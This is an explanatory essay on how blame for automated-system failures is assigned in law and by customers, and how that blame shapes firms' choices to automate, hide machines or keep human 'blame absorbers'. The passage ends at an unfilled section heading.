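# How public blame for machine failures affects the way firms automate

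## What it means to blame a firm for a machine's failure

Firms use automated systems for work that employees used to do, such as driving taxis, answering customers and screening job applicants. When one of these systems fails and somebody gets hurt or loses money, customers, judges and juries decide how much to blame the firm. Some legal scholars expect them to blame a firm more for a machine's failure than for the same failure by an employee. If they do, automating exposes firms to extra blame, which they have a reason to avoid or reduce.

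An invented example makes the pieces easier to keep apart. A taxi company runs some cars with drivers and some without. One evening a pedestrian steps into the road away from the crossing, looking at a phone. Low sun dazzles the taxi driver, who does not brake, and the taxi breaks the pedestrian's leg. A week later a driverless taxi hits another pedestrian on the same street in the same way, with the sun in its cameras. Each injury costs $100,000. (The pair follows one that Rachlinski and Wistrich (2022), in *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*, put to trial judges.)

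### Who can take the blame

The taxi company is the deployer, the firm that uses an automated system to serve customers or make decisions, whoever built it. The firm that built the driving software is the developer. One firm can be both, but often two are involved. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, for example, ran on a model from OpenAI. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how mock jurors divide fault, treats the division of fault between two such firms as mostly a matter for their contract. The division between the firms and everybody else usually matters more to the pedestrian.

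A driverless taxi has no employee at the wheel, but the company may pay someone in a control room to watch a dozen cars on screens. If that supervisor is blamed for a crash they had little power to prevent, they are a blame absorber. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that buckles to protect the rest. Users may also be blamed, though some have more control than others. A taxi passenger chooses little besides the destination, while someone who types instructions into a chatbot has far more control over what happens next. The victim can share the blame too, as the pedestrian with the phone probably does. People sometimes blame the machine itself, which creates a difficulty for the law.

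### Four kinds of penalty

In ordinary speech "blame" covers four things that need not move together.

Moral blame is the judgement that someone did wrong or ought to have done better. In a model by the psychologist Bertram Malle and colleagues, people judging unintended harm consider whether a party helped cause it, had an obligation to prevent it and was able to prevent it. Moral blame has no fixed total, so an onlooker can blame both the driver and the company completely.

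Legal fault is a finding by a judge or jury under a legal test. Only legal persons, meaning people and bodies such as companies, can carry it, and in most of the cases discussed here their shares must add up to 100%. Money owed is what the firm must pay once a court has applied its rules to those shares. Lost custom is the business that riders take to a rival taxi company because they have heard about the crash. No court decides it and no damages award caps it, so it can hurt a firm that wins its case.

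People without legal training distinguish between some kinds of blame. In a survey by Lima and colleagues, which Nguyen and colleagues cite, respondents held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines but expected developers to pay more.

### The rules that turn fault into money

Negligence is the ordinary basis for a claim after an accident. Under California's general rule, people are responsible for injuries they cause by "want of ordinary care or skill", according to an analysis for the California Legislature (2025). A claimant generally has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care and fell short of it, that the injury would not have happened otherwise, and that it was foreseeable. A court would compare the taxi driver's conduct with what a careful driver would have done in that low sun, which was probably to slow down. It could also find the company itself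 negligent, for example for putting someone behind the wheel for a fourteenth straight hour. With the driverless taxi, only the company's own negligence is at issue, such as whether it skipped a software update or kept sending cars down west-facing streets at sunset after several near misses.

Vicarious liability makes an employer answer for wrongs that employees commit in their work. The UNC School of Government's *Accidents Happen, But Who's Responsible* explains that this liability rests on the employment relationship and does not require any wrongdoing by the employer. The claimant must show that the employee was negligent and was doing the employer's business at the time. A taxi company that trained, rested and supervised its driver perfectly is still liable for the driver's negligence on the job, but generally not for negligence on a purely private errand.

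Strict product liability lets an injured person recover for harm from a product by proving that it was defective, without proving that anyone was careless. Under strict liability of any kind, according to an article in Lawfare, a firm may have to pay even if it took all due care. The rule for products protects bystanders such as the pedestrian, but Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, notes that it covers only products that a firm has sold or distributed commercially. The pedestrian would therefore most naturally sue whoever sold the taxi company its cars, and a company that wrote its own driving software and never sold it might escape the rule. Jurisdictions also differ on whether software is a product. A European Union directive treats it as one, according to the European Parliament's summary, and applies to products that reach the market after 8 December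 2026, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026). No American state has enacted strict liability for AI products. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, argues that existing tort law can cope with fairly modest changes, such as treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect.

Under comparative fault, the jury assigns each party a percentage of the fault, which determines how much each pays. A pedestrian who is 40% at fault for a $100,000 injury recovers $60,000. California adopted the system in 1975 in *Li v. Yellow Cab*. Before that, any fault on the victim's side defeated the whole claim. Under the state's standard instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 405. Comparative Fault of Plaintiff* (2026), jurors decide the percentage and the judge reduces the award. *CACI No. 1207A. Strict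 Liability* applies the same reduction in product cases. Some other American rules still bar a victim with any fault from recovering, and others bar a victim whose share reaches a threshold, most commonly 50% or 51%. Under "joint and several" liability, a victim can collect the full award from any one of several defendants, including one with 1% of the fault.

Under these rules, the damages a firm owes can differ greatly from the share of blame a jury assigns it. In *Diaz v. Carcamo* (2011), a car hit a truck, flew over the highway divider and severely injured a woman driving the other way. The jury gave 45% of the fault to the car's driver, 20% to the truck driver, and 35% to the trucking company for hiring and keeping a driver with a poor record. The trial judge combined the last two shares and charged the company with 55% of the $5 million in non-economic damages, or $2.75 million. The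 Supreme Court of California reversed and ordered a new trial. It held that because the company had admitted responsibility for any negligence by its driver, its own carelessness in hiring was no longer at issue, and it was liable only for the share of fault the jury gave the driver. The jurors evidently blamed the company more than its driver, but under the court's rule that could not increase the damages it owed.

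### Why a machine's fault has to go somewhere

In the first taxi's accident, the driver was careless and works for the company, so the company pays. Without a driver, no careless employee links the accident to the company. An AI system cannot be a defendant, carry legal fault or compensate anyone, as Nguyen and colleagues point out, so a court has to trace responsibility for the system's actions to a person or a company.

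Vicarious liability does not do this by itself, because there is no employee whose negligence could pass to the employer. The court in *Diaz* observed that if a truck driver is 0% at fault, a claim against the employer for careless hiring also comes to zero. It left room for claims based on the employer's independent failings, such as supplying a defective vehicle. The second pedestrian would have to argue something similar. Without proof of a defect or human carelessness, that pedestrian might recover nothing, although the company would have had to pay if a driver's moment of inattention had caused the crash. On this point, the firm with the machine may be better off than the firm with a driver.

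Several scholars would close the gap by treating the AI system as an employee and attributing its fault to the firm. Nguyen and colleagues support this on policy grounds, arguing that a company that replaced staff with software would face the same standard as one that hired people, and could not use the software's "autonomy" as a scapegoat. Ramakrishnan is sceptical, partly because it is hard to define carelessness by a machine. Suppose a chatbot tells a user that a poisonous mushroom is safe to eat. If it made the answer up, a court might call that negligent, as it would for a professional who invented facts for a client. If it took the answer from a faulty database that its developer had attached, the chatbot may have behaved with due care, and the developer would then escape this form of liability even though it had supplied the bad information.

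Since January 2026, section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code has barred defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's office, in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), described the measure as a simple but powerful guardrail. However, the taxi company may still dispute causation and foreseeability, and it may still argue that someone else was at fault, including the pedestrian. The statute also does not assign the machine's share of the blame to the deployer. Jurors who feel that the software was 20% to blame, and then learn that software cannot be at fault, must assign that 20% to someone. Nguyen and colleagues use the term "blame leakage" for cases where it goes to the user or the victim instead of the deployer.

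### A larger share of blame and a larger penalty

Suppose juries returned these verdicts on the two taxis. The first row is for the human-driven car, and the other three are possible verdicts for the driverless one.

| Verdict | Pedestrian's fault | Driver's fault | Company's own fault | Damages | Company pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi with a driver | 40% | 45% | 15% | $100,000 | $60,000 |
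| Driverless: company inherits the driver's share | 40% | – | 60% | $100,000 | $60,000 |
| Driverless: pedestrian's share also shrinks | 30% | – | 70% | $100,000 | $70,000 |
| Driverless: the award grows as well | 30% | – | 70% | $120,000 | $84,000 |

The first row adds the driver's share to the company's own. A Pennsylvania court did this in a case that Nguyen and colleagues cite, adding the employee's 19% to the employer's 45%. The total of 64% crossed the state's 60% threshold and exposed the employer to joint and several liability.

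In the second row the company's own fault has quadrupled and its bill has not changed. An experiment that asked people only how much they blamed the company would record a big increase, and the whole of it would come from the driver's absence from the list. In the third row the penalty does rise, by $10,000, and the pedestrian gains what the company loses. In the fourth the same broken leg has become more expensive. If *s* is the share of fault the company answers for and *D* is the award, the company pays *s* × *D*, and the increase over the first row is

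Δ*s* × *D* + *s* × Δ*D* + Δ*s* × Δ*D* = $10,000 + $12,000 + $2,000 = $24,000.

Lost business adds to that. Excess blame is the total difference, in money and lost business, between what a firm suffers when a machine causes a harm and what it suffers when an employee causes the same harm. It can be negative. It can also jump when the victim's share of the fault crosses a legal threshold. In a state that bars victims who are at least half at fault from recovering damages, if a pedestrian's share were 55% in the first accident and 45% in the second, the company's bill would rise from nothing to $55,000.

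A rise in excess blame may also have little to do with machines. Hans found that jurors held corporations to a higher standard of conduct than individuals. Removing the driver leaves the corporation as the only visible defendant, so even jurors with no feelings about software might judge the corporation more severely.

### The claim and three ways to respond

The claim to be tested is that excess blame is positive, meaning that a deployer suffers a larger total penalty when a machine causes a harm than when an employee causes the same harm. Researchers dispute this. Rachlinski and Wistrich list many experiments in which people blamed driverless cars more than drivers, and several in which they did not. In most of the latter, a human and a machine shared control.

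If the claim is right, the taxi company can respond in at least three ways. It can spend more on safety to reduce crashes, for example by installing better cameras or keeping its driverless cars off that street at sunset. It can keep people near the machine to take the blame, whether they have a real chance of stopping the car or are there only to be named in the accident report. It can also hide automation that is less visible than an empty driver's seat, for example by letting customers believe that a person read their complaint and refused the refund. Only the first response is sure to make pedestrians safer, and the amount of blame alone does not determine which is cheapest for the firm.

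If excess blame is negative, meaning that the public blames a company less for a machine's failure than for a person's, the company would have reason to advertise that a machine was in charge and to replace human drivers even where the machine was no safer.

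## Economic models of how blame changes a firm's choices

The taxi company may respond to blame with safer cars, a scapegoat or concealment, depending on what each would cost. Economists have a standard way to compare such costs, the accident model, which Brown set out in 1973 and Talley applied to driverless cars in *Automatorts* (2019).

### The accident model with a multiplier for blame

A firm chooses an amount *x* to spend on safety. More spending lowers the probability of an accident, *p*(*x*), though each extra dollar helps less than the one before. If an accident happens, the firm suffers a penalty *H* in damages and lost business. The firm picks *x* to make its expected cost as small as possible:

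*x* + *p*(*x*) × *H*

The firm keeps spending on safety until the last dollar saves exactly one dollar of expected penalty. If the penalty *H* equals all the harm the accident does, the firm's cheapest choice is also the best one for society, because the firm has taken everyone's costs into account.

Excess blame is the extra penalty a firm bears when a machine, rather than an employee, causes a harm. Suppose the firm loses *H* when an employee causes the harm and *m* × *H* when a machine does. At *m* = 1.44, a $1 million harm caused by a machine costs the firm $1.44 million, so excess blame is $440,000. Excess blame is zero at *m* = 1, where the public treats the two alike, and negative below 1.

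In this example with invented figures, a firm needs a task done for a year, and an accident would do $1 million of harm. If the firm uses a machine and spends *x* dollars on safety, the probability of an accident is 100/*x*, so spending $10,000 reduces it to 1%. Running the machine costs $30,000 before any safety spending. Staff cost $40,000 and have a 1.2% accident rate, which adds $12,000 of expected penalty, for a total of $52,000.

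The machine's expected penalty is *m* × $100,000,000/*x*. The sum of this penalty and *x* is smallest when *x* = 10,000 × √*m*. The expected penalty is then also $10,000 × √*m*, so the machine costs $30,000 + $20,000 × √*m* in total.

| Firm's choice | Safety spending | Chance of an accident | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | – | 1.20% | $52,000 |
| Machine, *m* = 1 | $10,000 | 1.00% | $50,000 |
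| Machine, *m* = 1.21 | $11,000 | 0.91% | $52,000 |
| Machine, *m* = 1.44 | $12,000 | 0.83% | $54,000 |
| Machine with a powerless supervisor, *m* = 1.44 | $8,490 | 1.18% | $48,970 |
| Hidden machine, 10% chance of discovery | $10,490 | 0.95% | $50,980 |

With no excess blame (*m* = 1), the firm automates. As *m* rises towards 1.21, it still automates but spends more on safety, so accidents fall. At *m* = 1.21 the machine and the staff cost the same. At *m* = 1.44 the machine would cost $54,000, more than the staff, so the firm keeps its staff even though the machine would be safer, and the accident rate rises to 1.2%.

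The value of *m* above which the firm would not automate depends on how much cheaper the machine is to run. If the machine cost $20,000 a year instead of $30,000, the firm would automate up to *m* = 2.56. Excess blame is therefore more likely to improve safety where software is far cheaper than people, and to block automation where the two cost nearly the same.

Negative excess blame causes a different kind of harm. At *m* = 0.25, the firm spends only $5,000 on safety, the accident rate rises to 2%, and the machine looks cheap to the firm at $40,000. Below about *m* = 0.69, the firm automates even though the machine hurts more people than the staff would.

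### Paying a person to take the blame

If the firm can hire a supervisor for $2,000 who prevents no accidents but takes half the blame, it faces *m*/2 instead of *m*, and the machine costs 32,000 + 20,000 × √(*m*/2). At *m* = 1.44 that is about $48,970, so the firm automates after all. Its safety spending drops to about $8,490, and the accident rate is 1.18%, only slightly lower than the staff's.

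Adding a supervisor saves the firm about $(5,860 × √*m* − 2,000) compared with running the machine alone. That is $3,860 at *m* = 1, $5,030 at *m* = 1.44 and $6,280 at *m* = 2. The supervisor, who absorbs blame, is therefore worth more when the public blames firms more for machine failures. A firm that would otherwise have kept its staff saves less, about $3,030 at *m* = 1.44. The supervisor keeps automation cheaper than staff until *m* reaches 2.

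Using a human supervisor to absorb blame may not protect the firm in court. If the supervisor is an employee and jurors find them negligent, the firm is vicariously liable for their share of the fault. The strategy should work better for limiting lost business, or when the person blamed is a contractor or a user.

A supervisor who halved the number of accidents but took none of the blame would be worth exactly as much to the firm as one who took half the blame but prevented no accidents, because the expected penalty is the same. The firm would spend $8,490 on safety in both cases, but the accident rate would be 0.59% with the first supervisor and 1.18% with the second. The firm has no financial reason to prefer the first, who probably costs more because the measures that make human oversight real cost money. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists such measures: reviewers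 form a judgement before they see the machine's recommendation, they have time to deliberate, and somebody checks for rubber-stamping by auditing a sample of the cases where they agreed with the machine.

### Hiding the machine

If the firm instead conceals the machine and nobody finds out, the public treats an accident as a staff error and *m* is 1. Discovery raises *m* to 2. If the chance of discovery after an accident is *q*, the expected multiplier is 1 + *q*. The concealed machine has a lower expected cost than staff when this multiplier is below 1.21, which requires a chance of discovery under 21%.

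A harsher reaction to concealment lowers the chance of discovery below which hiding the machine costs less than using staff. If discovery brought *m* = 5, that threshold would be about 5%. At *m* = 1.44, a supervised machine costs less than even a hidden one that nobody could ever discover, which would cost $50,000. Above *m* = 1.62, the undiscoverable machine is cheaper.

In this example, a hidden machine causes fewer accidents than staff because the firm still pays for harm that people blame on an employee. This reduction in accidents would disappear if hiding the machine also hid the accident or kept victims from learning they had a claim.

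*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) models a similar choice between staff and software. It adds reliability, compliance and reputational risks to the cost of AI, and a single risk term to the cost of human workers. Where these risk-adjusted costs differ across tasks, a firm may use a mix of people and machines even if no rule sets a minimum number of people. The model takes the size of each risk as given, like *m* in the example above, so it does not explain how firms might reduce the risks by shifting blame.

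### Drivers and machines under different rules

The worked example leaves out the victim's own precautions. Talley models care by both sides and shows how the liability rule affects each. Injurers take no care if they never have to pay, and victims take none if injurers always have to pay, whatever the victim did. A negligence rule leads both to take care, provided courts set the required standard at the efficient level. The injurer meets the standard to avoid liability, and the victim takes care because they will then bear any loss.

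A driverless car cannot take more or less care in the moment. In this model, its software handles every situation the designers anticipated and behaves unpredictably in all others, so the firm takes more precaution by paying to prepare for more situations. The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 carried one lidar (a laser sensor that measures distance), while Uber's earlier test cars had seven.

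Two rules can lead both the firm and the potential victim to take the right amount of care. One is strict liability with a defence for cases where the victim was careless, and the other is a negligence rule applied to the design. When no reasonable precaution would have prevented an accident, the firm pays under strict liability and the victim bears the loss under negligence. American states mostly judge human drivers by negligence, so a firm that replaces its drivers with machines under strict liability takes on losses that victims would otherwise have borne. Talley concludes that too few firms would switch.

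The taxi company's problem can therefore arise without public bias. Suppose the staff in the example always take the care the law requires, so their accidents cost the firm nothing. Staff then cost $40,000, while a machine for which the firm is strictly liable costs $50,000 even at *m* = 1. The firm keeps the staff, although the machine would have fewer accidents and cost society $2,000 less. If courts judged the machine by negligence as well and required $10,000 of safety spending, it would also cost $40,000, however large *m* was, because a firm that met the standard would owe nothing. Excess blame could then affect the firm only through lost customers, or through jurors who demanded a higher standard from machines.

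Some states, including Oklahoma and Pennsylvania, have refused to let a victim's carelessness reduce the award in product liability cases. In the model, this rule leads pedestrians and other people outside the driverless car to take too little care.

### Making the developer pay for what is left

Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2021), in *Liability for robots II*, propose a rule they call manufacturer residual liability. Under this rule, a careless operator pays for the accident, and a careless victim bears their own loss. If neither was careless, the manufacturer pays, whether or not the robot had a defect. The manufacturer is the developer, and the operator is the robot's user, who in a business would usually work for the deployer.

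The proposed rule places the remaining liability on the developer because a court can find out whether an operator ignored a warning or skipped maintenance, but can hardly determine how much research the developer should have done on safer software. Under the rule, the court doesn't have to decide this, because the developer bears the cost of too little research and can work out the right amount itself.

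The mathematics is the same as in the taxi example. The developer spends *r* on research and faces an expected liability of *wzpL*/*r*, where *w* and *z* measure how much the operator and the victim do the risky activity, *p* depends on how careful they are, and *L* is the loss. The total is smallest when *r* = √(*wzpL*), so multiplying the loss by some factor would multiply research spending by the square root of that factor. The developer also has to cover its expected liability in the robot's price, which makes dangerous robots more expensive than safe ones and pushes buyers towards safety even if they cannot judge it.

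Under this rule, careful operators and victims expect to pay nothing, so they do too much of the risky activity. Guerra and colleagues suggest that the developer could charge operators for use, for example with a per-mile fee equal to the liability each mile creates. The developer could not collect such a charge from a stranger who has no contract with either firm.

In Guerra and colleagues' model, the developer owes nothing if the operator was careless, so it has a good reason to build robots that record what operators do. The researchers count this as an advantage because it helps keep operators careful. But the model assumes that courts always judge carelessness correctly. If jurors tend to blame whoever was nearest the controls, the developer could use the same records to shift liability to a blame absorber who could have done little to prevent the accident. The model also excludes fully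 autonomous robots and assumes the operator has some control, even if only over maintenance or warnings, so it does not cover a supervisor with no power to prevent accidents.

Langlais and Li (2024), in *Which Liability Laws for Artificial Intelligence?*, study a monopolist whose robot drives itself in some conditions and hands control to the user in others. In the model, every combination of strict liability and negligence leads the monopolist to maintain the robot properly and the user to take proper care, but under any of them the monopolist may still spend too much or too little on research.

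### Damages that cancel out

*On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shavell, 2019) examines strict liability in a model where every car drives itself and every accident involves two cars. Each owner loses $25,000 in an accident, so the social cost is $50,000. With no liability, each owner considers only their own loss and buys too little safety. For example, a $1,000 safety feature that prevents 0.025 accidents a year is worth $1,250 to society but only $625 to the buyer, who therefore doesn't buy it.

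Strict liability does not change this. Each owner pays the other $25,000 and receives $25,000, so each still loses $25,000. Making the manufacturers liable does not help either. They compensate owners for their losses but recover the damages through a fee per mile, so an accident still costs each owner $25,000. Shavell proposes paying the damages to the state instead. Each owner then bears a $25,000 loss and pays another $25,000, and so faces the full social cost.

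A multiplier on damages cancels out in the same way. If juries doubled awards against driverless cars, each owner would pay $50,000, receive $50,000 and still bear the original loss. Lost business does not cancel out, because no victim receives what the firm loses.

The result holds only for accidents in which everyone is both a possible injurer and a possible victim. It does not apply to a taxi that hits a pedestrian, since the pedestrian does not pay the taxi company's fares or own a car that might harm the company. Guerra and colleagues also object that victims who get nothing have no reason to sue, so many accidents might never reach a court.

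### When only the deployer pays

Most models so far are about how liability affects the machine's maker. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) assumes that deployers bear all the losses from accidents. One developer provides a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it in a customer-service chatbot. If the chatbot gives unqualified legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency bears the fine or the damage to its reputation. The developer loses nothing directly, but it can charge more for a safer model.

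The developer first decides how much safety training to do. Each firm then bargains with it over the access fee, adds safety training of its own, and decides how much to sell. Ignoring what the developer has already done, a firm aims for a safety level of

(β × *b* × *A* / λ)^(1/(1+β))

where *b* is the size of the accident costs that training can reduce, *A* is how strongly the firm's profit responds to its costs, λ is the price of safety data, and β describes how quickly accidents fall as data accumulates. At β = 1 this is a square root again, and doubling the accident costs raises the safety level by 41%.

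Competition generally makes each firm spend more than would maximise the industry's total profit. This is because a firm that cuts its accident costs takes sales from its rivals, which doesn't benefit the industry as a whole. For example, with β = 1 and five firms whose services are fairly close substitutes (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1), the formulas put each firm's target about 53% above the level that would maximise joint profit.

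However, more competition can reduce safety. Going from two such firms to five lowers each firm's safety target by about 17%, because each sells less and so has fewer accidents whose costs it can avoid.

The developer may invest too little in safety because bargaining gives it only part of what that work is worth to its customers. If it has half the bargaining power, charges a subscription, and its data carries over to the firms' tasks with an exponent of 0.5, it collects about a quarter of the safety data that would be best for the industry. The firms would together pay for more, but each bargains alone.

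This shortfall does not necessarily make the chatbots less safe. Firms that do their own training add enough to reach the same target however much the developer has done, so a developer that does too little makes safety more expensive without reducing it. Total safety is too low in markets where the developer should have gone beyond the firms' target. But when the developer has many customers, its training helps all of them at once, and it may do so much that the firms do none.

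Tsoy finds that higher fines raise safety and lower profits, and may slow adoption. This agrees with the worked example, in which more blame leads the firm to improve the machine until it gives the machine up. But Tsoy assumes that everyone profits from adopting the model and that all firms are alike. The analysis also covers only ordinary errors, not catastrophes, so it cannot show the point at which a firm goes back to staff.

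### People who follow or override an algorithm

Often a machine only advises, and an employee or a professional decides. In *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules*, Obidzinski and Oytana (2025) ask how to divide liability between the maker of such a tool and its user when a wrong decision harms a third party. In their model, the maker chooses how accurate the tool is, and the user chooses how much effort to put into thinking about the decision, which courts cannot observe. For example, when a scan suggests that a patient has cancer, the doctor must still work out whether aggressive treatment would help that patient.

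If users judge the tool's accuracy correctly, they should bear all the liability. A user who will pay for mistakes will also pay more for an accurate tool, so the maker has the right incentive to improve it. If users trust the tool too much, they think too little about their decisions, and the maker can exploit their error and choose the wrong level of accuracy. Moving some liability to the maker often corrects the level of accuracy and, under certain conditions, also leads users to think harder.

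Guerra and colleagues recommend nearly the reverse, mostly because they make a different assumption about what buyers know. Obidzinski and Oytana's case for leaving liability with the user holds only while the user can tell a good tool from a bad one. Guerra and colleagues assume that buyers cannot see how safe a robot is when they buy it, so they put the remaining liability on the manufacturer, where the buyer's ignorance does no harm. Their assumption is probably closer to the truth for a firm buying a chatbot or a screening tool.

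*Artificial Intelligence on Call* (Dai and Singh, 2021) models a doctor who can choose a standard or a nonstandard treatment, such as a higher dose of a cancer drug. The doctor decides whether to consult an AI system, and then whether to follow its recommendation. The paper compares present American practice, in which the usual standard of care determines liability, with a proposal to make the AI's recommendation the standard. The table shows when the doctor is liable if the patient is harmed.

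| AI recommends | Doctor prescribes | Liable under present practice | Liable if the AI sets the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | No | No |
| Standard | Nonstandard | Yes | Yes |
| Nonstandard | Standard | No | Yes |
| Nonstandard | Nonstandard | Yes | No |

Under present practice, the AI's advice also serves as evidence. A doctor who departs from the standard treatment faces more liability if the AI advised against doing so, and less if the AI advised it, than if the doctor had never consulted the AI.

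In the model, doctors may be more likely to use the AI when they are confident than when they are unsure. A confident doctor earns a fee for using it and runs little risk of a contrary recommendation. A less certain doctor may avoid it, because a contrary recommendation would be on record if the treatment went wrong. A more accurate AI can make this worse for some patients, since ignoring its recommendation becomes riskier for the doctor. Letting the AI set the standard of care helps some patients and harms others.

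Under the rule in the last column of the table, doctors are penalized for wrongly overriding the machine but never for going along with it. A hospital that relied on doctors to catch the machine's mistakes would probably catch fewer of them under this rule.

### Lost customers in place of lawsuits

The worked example adds damages and lost business together in *H*, but economists disagree about how far one can stand in for the other. In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) argue that lawsuits over widely sold products add little safety at a high cost, because customers stop buying products they hear are dangerous and regulators step in. By their account, it takes more than a dollar in legal expenses, on average, to get a dollar to a victim. They say the same reasoning applies to services. Goldberg and Zipursky (2010) defend product liability in their reply,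 *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*.

Polinsky and Shavell argue that the case for liability is stronger when the victims are strangers to the firm. When a factory explosion damages nearby houses, the homeowners were never customers, so they have no purchases to withhold. On this view, the taxi company's passengers need the courts less than the pedestrian does. Customers whom a chatbot misleads would be in the passengers' position if the chatbot is widely used and they find out that it misled them, since customers who never notice a mistake are unlikely to take their business elsewhere because of it.

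Ganuza, Gomez and Robles (2016), in *Product Liability versus Reputation*, start from the observation that punishing a firm through the market also causes losses. Passengers who desert a taxi company, for example, give up rides they may have wanted. In the paper's model, the law reduces these losses, so liability and reputation can reinforce as well as replace each other. Manna, De Chiara and colleagues study an online platform that polices its sellers and whose customers punish it for bad products. In their model, making the platform legally liable can raise or lower spending on safety, though it generally leaves people better off.

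The argument about strangers assumes that customers care only about their own risk. If passengers leave a taxi company because its car hit a pedestrian, the company suffers a market penalty for hurting a stranger, and a multiplier for machines could apply to that penalty as well as to damages.

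## Experiments on customers after a service or brand failure

Marketing researchers have studied how customers react to a firm's failures mainly through vignette experiments, in which people read a short account of an event and answer questions about it. The researchers randomly assign participants to versions that differ in one detail, such as whether an employee or an algorithm made the mistake, so any reliable difference between the groups' answers comes from that detail.

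The results are mixed. People tend to think better of a company, and complain about it less, after an algorithm's mistake than after an employee's. But they hold the company more responsible for a failure when a robot serves them than when an employee does, and they take one machine's failure as a sign that other machines will fail too.

### Leniency towards algorithms

Srinivasan and Abi (2021), in *When Algorithms Fail*, ran eight experiments on companies in trouble. In each, the company fared better when a simple algorithm had made the mistake than when its staff had.

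In a preliminary test, 403 online participants rated an invented investment company on a seven-point scale. When nothing had gone wrong, they rated it about the same whether it relied on algorithms (5.55) or employees (5.31). After a mistake that lost customers money, they rated it 4.55 if a computer program had made the mistake and 3.63 if a financial manager had. The gap after the mistake was therefore not simply a preference for companies that use algorithms.

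The gap was smaller for a real brand. Srinivasan and Abi showed 251 people a New York Times tweet about the recall of 4.8 million Fiat Chrysler vehicles with a cruise control problem. People rated the brand 4.59 when they read that an algorithm had caused the defect and 4.17 when they read that employees had caused it. The difference was about a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), compared with just over half for the investment company.

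People also acted more leniently toward firms when an algorithm was at fault, though the stakes were small. In one experiment, an electronics retailer had raised money for the World Health Organization with an advertisement about destroying "the Chinese Virus", then apologised. The 157 participants could donate up to $1.50 of their pay for the study through the retailer. They gave 21 cents on average if algorithms had designed the advertisement, and 8 cents if managers had. In another experiment, a website had given poor young couples bad financial advice and now wanted help writing career tips. Participants offered 3.19 tips on average if an algorithm had made the mistake, and 2.49 if an employee had.

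Srinivasan and Abi attribute this leniency to agency, the capacity to intend and act. People see less agency in an algorithm, so they blame it less, and the brand benefits. In the Fiat Chrysler experiment, participants saw less agency in the algorithm than in the employees (3.65 against 4.87) and blamed it less (4.53 against 5.11). These ratings accounted for only part of the difference in attitudes to the brand.

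Participants who read that algorithms had designed the retailer's advertisement still rated human involvement in the error at 5.81 out of 7, against 6.29 for those who read about managers. The experiment therefore came close to comparing a mistake by people with a mistake by people using a program. Many of the differences in the paper are only just statistically significant, although the leniency also appeared in the preregistered experiments.

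The leniency disappeared under four conditions. The table gives average attitudes to the brand after the failure, on the seven-point scale, where higher is better.

| Condition | Failure and participants | Algorithm without the feature | Algorithm with the feature | Employees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human name ("Charles") | Investment losses; 372 online | 4.25 | 3.74 | 3.63 |
| Machine learning | Offensive posts in Twitter timelines; 310 online | 4.76 | 4.21 | 4.20 |
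| Subjective task | University wrongly rejects Asian American applicants; 400 online | 4.46 (test scores) | 3.76 (personality) | 3.99 (test scores), 4.28 (personality) |
| Interaction with the customer | Stylists sell customers expensive clothes that don't suit them; 328 students | 3.82 | 3.41 | 3.37 without, 3.48 with |

In three of the four cases, the brand fared about as well as one whose employees had made the mistake. Srinivasan and Abi argue that each feature makes the algorithm seem more human, so people treat its mistake more like a person's. That could explain why an algorithm's mistake would hurt a brand as much as a person's, but not why it hurt the university more when the task was to judge personality. Participants may also have blamed the university for letting a program rate anybody's courage or kindness.

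These conditions matter more now than in 2021. A customer-service chatbot built on a large language model has learned from data, holds a conversation and often has a name, and customers ask it questions that call for judgement. If the results carry over, firms that deploy one should expect little leniency, and perhaps none, when it fails.

### Fewer complaints and easier refusals

*Three Essays on Consumer Interaction with Artificial Intelligence* (Huang, 2021) reports three experiments, each with about 120 people, in which participants imagined a disastrous holiday, a poor investment portfolio or a disappointing meal plan. Either an employee or an AI system that drew on the customer's own past behaviour had made the choices. In all three experiments, participants were less willing to speak ill of the company when the AI had chosen. For the holiday, their willingness averaged 5.41 out of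 7 after the AI's failure and 6.18 after the employee's.

Huang then repeated the holiday experiment with 198 people, half of whom read about a trip that went well. After a bad trip, people were again less willing to speak ill of the company with the AI (4.37 against 5.20). Dissatisfaction was nearly the same (6.14 against 6.39), and so was blame for the company (5.02 against 5.31). Huang concludes that customers of the AI are just as unhappy and blame the firm just as much, but are less willing to speak ill of it.

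The evidence for equal blame is weaker than the evidence for fewer complaints. Huang measured blame with a single question, whether the company was "solely responsible", and each group had only about 50 people. A study with groups that small will usually miss a difference of less than about half a standard deviation, and the differences in company responsibility that other researchers have found are smaller than that.

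Huang attributes this silence to embarrassment. An AI that has learned a customer's tastes feels a little like part of the customer, so criticising its choices reflects badly on the customer too. A fifth experiment, with 205 people, supports this. When the AI relied on other customers' data instead, willingness to speak ill of the company rose from 4.32 to 5.21, about the level for the human travel agent in the earlier experiment. The effect should therefore help a firm that runs a personalised recommendation service, but not a taxi company, whose software has no data on the passenger's tastes.

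Customers also seem to accept deliberate bad treatment more readily from a machine. Garvey, Kim and Duhachek found in *Bad News?* that people respond better to a worse-than-expected offer when it comes from an AI, and to a better-than-expected offer when it comes from a person. Their example is a passenger who takes an Uber downtown and finds that the ride back costs three times as much. People don't see a high price from a machine as greedy or a low one as kind.

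Garvey and colleagues advise managers to let an AI deliver price rises, cancellations and rejections, but acknowledge that using a machine to get customers to accept poor offers raises an ethical problem. For a firm that refuses many refunds, this means negative excess blame, which gives it a reason to automate the refusals even if the machine judges the claims no better.

### More responsibility for the company

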